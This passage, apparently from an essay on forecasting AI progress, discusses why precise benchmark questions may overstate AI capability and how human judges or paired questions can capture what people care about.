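One objection to precise forecasts is that the things people care about most are the hardest to specify. Good judgement, noticing what matters, and knowing when an experiment has gone wrong are hard to grade. The record suggests that sets of precise questions therefore tend to make AI look more capable than it is. Planned Obsolescence says it chose its milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. Developers can make this bias worse by training models for what the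 questions test.

A forecast can leave room for judgement by specifying who decides the outcome, without specifying every feature of the answer. Leaving the forecast vague only postpones the argument until everyone knows the result and has a stake in how the question is settled. To judge an animation, for example, the Remote Labor Index has people compare the AI system's work with a professional's rather than apply a formula. The 2022 tournament went further and asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. Bostrom could be wrong, and one person's opinion is a crude way to define AGI, but it will be clear whose forecast was better.

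The paired question also answers part of the objection, because it lets forecasters predict the gap between the test and what people care about. If models keep passing the first question and failing the second, the results will show how bad a proxy the test was. The pair still won't cover some of what people mean by "truly", including whether the system understands anything. A forecaster who cares mainly about that should say that no result by 2028 would settle it.
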